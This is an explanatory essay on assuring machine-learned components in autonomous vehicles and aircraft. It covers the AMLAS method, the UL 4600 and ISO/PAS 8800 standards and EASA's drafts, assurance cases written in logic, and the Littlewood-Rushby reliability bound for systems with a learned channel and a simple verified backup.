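The University of York publishes AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each ends with an argument pattern, a reusable outline of claims that engineers complete with their own evidence. The method focuses mainly on networks trained on labelled examples before deployment. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) presents a journal version of the method. Teams have applied it in healthcare, cars and aircraft.

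AMLAS does not require symbolic methods, but they can contribute at every stage:

| Stage | What a rule, proof or monitor can supply | What needs data, trials or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A reason to ask less of the network, if a conventional backup exists | Which hazards exist and how much risk is acceptable |
| 2. Requirements | Formulas that a solver can check for contradictions | Whether the formulas express the safety requirement |
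| 3. Data | Rules that catch impossible labels | Representative examples with correct labels |
| 4. Learning | A training penalty or a compliance layer | How well the network handles new examples |
| 5. Verification | A proof for a whole range of inputs | Error rates, and evidence that the proof's model fits |
| 6. Deployment | Monitors for outputs and assumptions | Trials of the complete system |

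Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In the first stage, engineers require that when the car is 50 metres away, the component identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. In the second stage, they turn this into testable numbers, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. No formula can determine whether 0.93 is enough, but geometry can convert the pixel error into a distance on the road. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, an error of 5 pixels at 50 metres is 5/1,000 × 50 = 0.25 metres sideways.

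Engineers can check whether the requirements are the right ones by asking experts to review them or by simulating a system that obeys them. Symbolic rules suit simulation because the simulator can execute them directly. A simulation would show that a car following the stop rule with perfect predicates runs over a fallen cyclist, but only if the scenario includes one.

The third stage depends almost entirely on data, which must be relevant to the operating domain, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure in which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A written requirement for balance would have exposed the problem, but only data from more women could have solved it. In the fourth stage, engineers record how they trained the network and why. This record should include any training penalty, but the network still has to pass its tests.

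Formal proofs are used in the fifth stage of AMLAS. Every requirement must be checked with a test, a proof or both, and the checkers must be sufficiently independent of the developers. If engineers choose a proof, they must justify how they translated the requirement into a formal property. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof can be correct and still mean little to the people who deploy the system. For example, a proof that a network's output for one image stays the same under any change of less than 0.06 in the pixel values is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

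Engineers must also show that the formal model represents the trained network and that its assumptions about the surroundings are valid. The argument pattern has a box for this claim, but the guidance does not develop it. The limit on the crosswind car's sensor error, the rounding on an aircraft's chip and the susceptance of a power line would all belong in that box. AMLAS has a similar undeveloped box for the claim that the test platform represents the real one.

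*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The full process produces 34 documents and other items of evidence. A formal proof would appear mainly in two of them, the verification results and the log of how engineers obtained those results. The count gives a rough idea of how much work remains after a solver reports success, though it doesn't measure how important each item is.

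The last stage covers the component's use in the vehicle, including monitors. If engineers verified a pedestrian detector only for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control to a human driver when it gets too dark. In the safety argument, engineers have to show both that the monitor detects dangerous errors and that the response is safe. For example, handing over control is unsafe if the driver is asleep.

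Domain knowledge can also compensate for known errors. People do not vanish, so if the detector misses a known pedestrian for a few frames, the software can assume she is still there. In another example, from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector is right in 80% of frames, and the majority result over a series of frames is used. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. However, if the detector misses a pedestrian because of her dark coat, it will probably miss her in all five. Engineers need recordings of real sequences to find out whether the errors are independent.

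### UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA

Standards for automated vehicles leave engineers much the same choice between tests and proofs. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case that addresses many listed topics, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for road tests. A manufacturer may therefore include a proof, but must still cover sensors, maintenance and the other listed topics.

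UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true in service. Symbolic rules are useful here because software can count how often they are violated. If the case claims that a car almost never falls below its RSS distance, engineers can use the car's logs to find out that the claim is false before anyone is hurt.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards. One covers hazards from faulty electronics and software, and the other covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a camera cannot see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for safety requirements for the AI system, controls on the data, an assurance argument, and monitoring after release.

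Aviation has no binding rules of this kind for AI yet, and the drafts from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) differ on whether they cover symbolic systems. In November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments accepted until 12 August. The draft adds symbolic AI to the guidance, which covered only machine learning in the previous issue, from March 2024. A company that wants to certify a neurosymbolic system therefore has draft guidance to follow, but no proposed rule covers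 its system. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says applicants should show that a system performs its intended function safely within its declared operating domain, and should link this evidence to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service. The agency adds that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training. A proof about a finished network would therefore not replace the records of where its training data came from.

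The same paper says that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. This could help engineers who use a language model to write proofs. A small program can check each proof, so they would not have to show that the model is reliable. The exemption would be much harder to claim for a model that drafts specifications, because no program can verify that a formula expresses what an engineer meant.

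A personal blog, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of the new draft. According to the blog, EASA distinguishes knowledge-based AI from ordinary software with hand-written rules. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each action to a line of code. A knowledge-based system has a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences, so engineers must also show that the knowledge it uses is correct, complete and representative. If the final version keeps this distinction, the stop rule in a fixed compliance layer would probably count as ordinary software. The drone's landing rules, which a logic engine combines with uncertain facts, might then count as knowledge-based AI.

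*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that the agency sets objectives but has issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Applicants therefore have to persuade the agency case by case that a proof provides as much assurance as they think it does.

### Writing the argument in logic

An assurance case is a chain of reasoning, so engineers can write it in logic and use a program to check it for gaps. CLARISSA, a DARPA-funded project that included Honeywell, SRI and the British safety consultancy Adelard, built tools for this. The project uses Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, in which authors should make most steps of the argument strictly deductive and actively search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

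Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, explain how the translation works. For each box in the diagram of a case, the author records an object, a property and an environment, such as "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". The tool then exports the case as a logic program. Evidence becomes facts, arguments become rules, and the top claim becomes a question for the solver. The assurance case for the stop rule could become

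stops_in_time(car) :- sees(car), commands_stop(car), halts(car), rule_complete(car), not open_doubt(car).

If nobody has supplied evidence for *halts*, the solver cannot derive *stops_in_time*. When asked for the negation of the claim, it then returns an explanation that leads to the missing evidence. If a reviewer records a concern that all test images come from summer, the solver withdraws its conclusion until somebody resolves the concern. Standard logic would suit safety arguments poorly because a new premise never removes a conclusion.

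The word "not" has the same weakness here as in the drone's landing rules. The program treats *open_doubt* as false whenever nobody has recorded a doubt, even if reviewers never looked for one.

Authors can add rules about what a good case should contain. Murugesan and colleagues describe six kinds of check:

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| The top claim follows and no defeater is open | The software is fit for purpose |
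| The authors have used templates correctly | A template for static analysis has all the evidence it demands |
| Claims do not contradict each other | Nothing has both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" |
| Each claim has the support it needs | Conformance with a testing standard requires that the tests passed and covered both requirements and code |
| Everything of one type has the required property | Every assessment is complete |
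| Templates are compatible | The case does not combine testing for one level of criticality with code coverage for another |

Murugesan and colleagues' published example is ArduCopter, an open-source drone system. The case is an argument that the software can carry out surveillance missions safely and securely because it has three properties: it meets its intent, it is correct, and it is innocuous, meaning roughly that it does no unacceptable harm. The check on assessments found that nothing in the case showed the security assessment was complete. They also show, as an illustration, what the tool would report if the property "innocuous" were missing.

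The gap in the security assessment is a fault in the argument but not necessarily in the drone, because somebody may have completed the assessment and forgotten to record it. A careful reader with a checklist could also have found the gap. The tool is more useful for cases with hundreds of claims that change with every software release, since it can repeat all the checks each time.

Murugesan and colleagues use a more everyday example to explain why such checks are difficult. A father must decide whether a student named Tim is a safe enough driver to take his teenage son to a football game. The case includes the claim that Tim has never had an accident, but one of the testimonials mentions a minor collision that never reached the official record. The case also contains nothing about the condition of Tim's car. A solver would find the contradiction only if somebody had entered the collision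 as a fact, and it would miss the lack of evidence about the car unless a rule required that evidence. In both instances a person must first notice what matters, and the tool then ensures that nobody overlooks it in later versions.

The solver also does not check the quality of the evidence, so if the case contains the fact that the tests passed, the solver uses it whether the tests were good or bad. The ASCE editor can use a language model to fill in the objects and properties from the English text, though Murugesan and colleagues call this support limited.

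### Graydon's objection

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Patrick Graydon of NASA surveyed proposals to formalise assurance arguments and the evidence for their benefits. He concluded that nobody had shown that formal logic improves these arguments enough to justify the effort. Formal logic can also limit who can review an argument. An assurance case is supposed to let engineers, managers and regulators challenge the reasoning, and many of them cannot read formulas.

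A solver detects logical mistakes, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. If accidents result mostly from other kinds of mistakes, such as relying on an irrelevant test or forgetting a hazard, a formally valid argument may make reviewers too confident.

CLARISSA partly addresses the concern about readers. The English text stays in the diagram, the author adds only a few formal labels, and people can browse the solver's explanations on a page. The tool also checks more than form, because experts can write rules that encode what they know about good evidence in their field. But each rule is another piece of symbolic knowledge that may be wrong or incomplete.

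Murugesan and colleagues report "positive feedback" from people who write and evaluate assurance cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but they do not compare the faults that reviewers found with and without the tool, so they do not supply the evidence that Graydon wanted. To test the tool properly, researchers would plant known faults in several cases, give half the reviewers the tool, and measure how many faults each group found, how long it took, and how often it approved a bad case. In a study by Vatsa and colleagues, a tool made reviewers of access-control policies far more accurate. That study suggests that such experiments are feasible and gives some reason to expect a benefit, though checking which requests a policy allows is a much narrower task than judging whether an aircraft is safe.

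### What a proof is worth in numbers

A logic program can show that a claim follows from the evidence, but regulators also want to know how often a system will fail. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how a proof can help estimate this. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. One channel, like a learned controller, is complicated and certainly has faults. The other is a backup so simple that it may have none.

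Engineers generally cannot multiply the failure rates of two channels, for the same reason as with a camera and a laser scanner in heavy snow. If the learned channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup once in 100, the system could still fail as often as once in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different quantity for the backup, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least some demand. The argument has four steps:

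1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. The backup can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails whenever the learned channel does.
4. The backup either has a fault or does not before the demand arrives. For someone who knows both probabilities, learning which is the case gives no information about whether the learned channel will fail on this demand.

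The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ P(learned channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

If the learned channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound on the system's failure rate is 1 in 100,000. To support that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 realistic demands without a failure. They would need only about 3,000 to support the learned channel's rate of 1 in 1,000, so a convincing argument about the backup can replace most of the testing.

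The figure of 1 in 100 is a judgement that if 100 teams built and checked such a backup with the same care, roughly one of the backups would have a fault that could matter. A proof lowers the figure but can't reduce it to zero, since the solver may have a bug, the chip may round differently than the proof assumes or, above all, the specification may be wrong. "Perfect" here means that the backup never fails when the system needs it, so a backup that correctly implements the wrong rule doesn't qualify.

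This excludes many monitors for learned systems. A backup that gets the symbol *pedestrian* from a camera network will almost certainly miss one eventually, so its probability of imperfection is practically 1, and the bound is no better than the learned channel's 1 in 1,000. The method suits backups with simple inputs and rules, such as a mechanical limit switch or a check on a measured voltage. For an RSS monitor, it could apply to the braking calculation, but the safety case would need separate numbers for the sensors that measure the gap.

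The fourth step also assumes that the two probabilities are known, but in practice assessors are uncertain about both, and their doubts may be connected. Suppose an assessor sees a 1 in 10 chance that the company misunderstood the hazard. If it did, the learned channel fails once in 100 demands and the backup has a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, both channels are flawless. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the bound is now 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the product of the averages.

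Littlewood and Rushby handle this by assigning a separate probability to doubts that affect both channels and assuming that both always fail in such cases. They treat other doubts as independent. If the probability of a shared misunderstanding is 1 in 10,000, it adds 10 in 100,000 to the original bound of 1 in 100,000. Almost all the risk then comes from the specification, so a better proof about the backup would hardly reduce it.

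Backups can also cause accidents by stepping in when they should not, and Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such false alarms. If a car's learned planner makes a dangerous error ten times in a million hours, and its monitor again has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound on errors that get past the monitor is 0.1 per million hours. If the monitor also brakes hard without cause once in 10,000 hours, and one in 100 of those stops leads to a collision, it causes one collision per million hours, ten times that bound. A more cautious monitor would miss fewer errors but cause more needless stops. A safety case that reports only the proof against missed errors leaves out the higher rate in this example, that of collisions caused by the monitor.

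### Foundation models behind a checked interface

The same division between a capable channel and a simple one appears in proposals for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many robots. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should use the model as an assistant rather than try to make it the trusted part, with other components checking its outputs wherever someone can specify what is correct. During operation, a monitor checks a learned controller and can switch to a simpler, verified one.

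Their design places a symbolic world model between perception and planning. Like the drone's scene graph, it lists objects, their properties and their relations, but it also has a contract that specifies what the perception component assumes and what it should deliver. The contract defines the units, the coordinate system, how long a report remains valid, how to express uncertainty, and what to report when the component cannot determine something. Zheng and colleagues warn that such a contract guarantees nothing by itself. It does give testers, verifiers and the monitor the same specification to work from.

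Such a contract can quantify the assumptions of a proof. Engineers might compare the reported positions of pedestrians with their true positions in several thousand test scenes and find that 95% of the errors are below 0.8 metres. If the car must stay 2 metres away from people, the planner keeps 2.8 metres from each reported position. A proof about the planner then covers every pedestrian whose reported position is off by less than 0.8 metres. The other 5% of errors remain in the safety case as a measured risk, and the percentage holds only in conditions like those of the test scenes.

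The proposal is a research agenda without results from a complete system. Zheng and colleagues list unsolved problems that include making the symbolic description accurate, combining different kinds of evidence, and certifying a system over its lifetime. Some foundation models also have no suitable point at which to apply the contract. A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions directly into movements. Engineers would have to split it up or add a component that extracts the symbols, and then show that those symbols describe what the model is responding to.

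The monitor can work without that split, but it needs a sensible response when the answer about its surroundings is "unknown". At ten images a second, a perception component that reports "unknown" for one image in 1,000 does so every 100 seconds on average. Stopping each time would make the car useless, but ignoring every such report would remove the protection, so the contract also has to state how many consecutive unknown images justify a stop.
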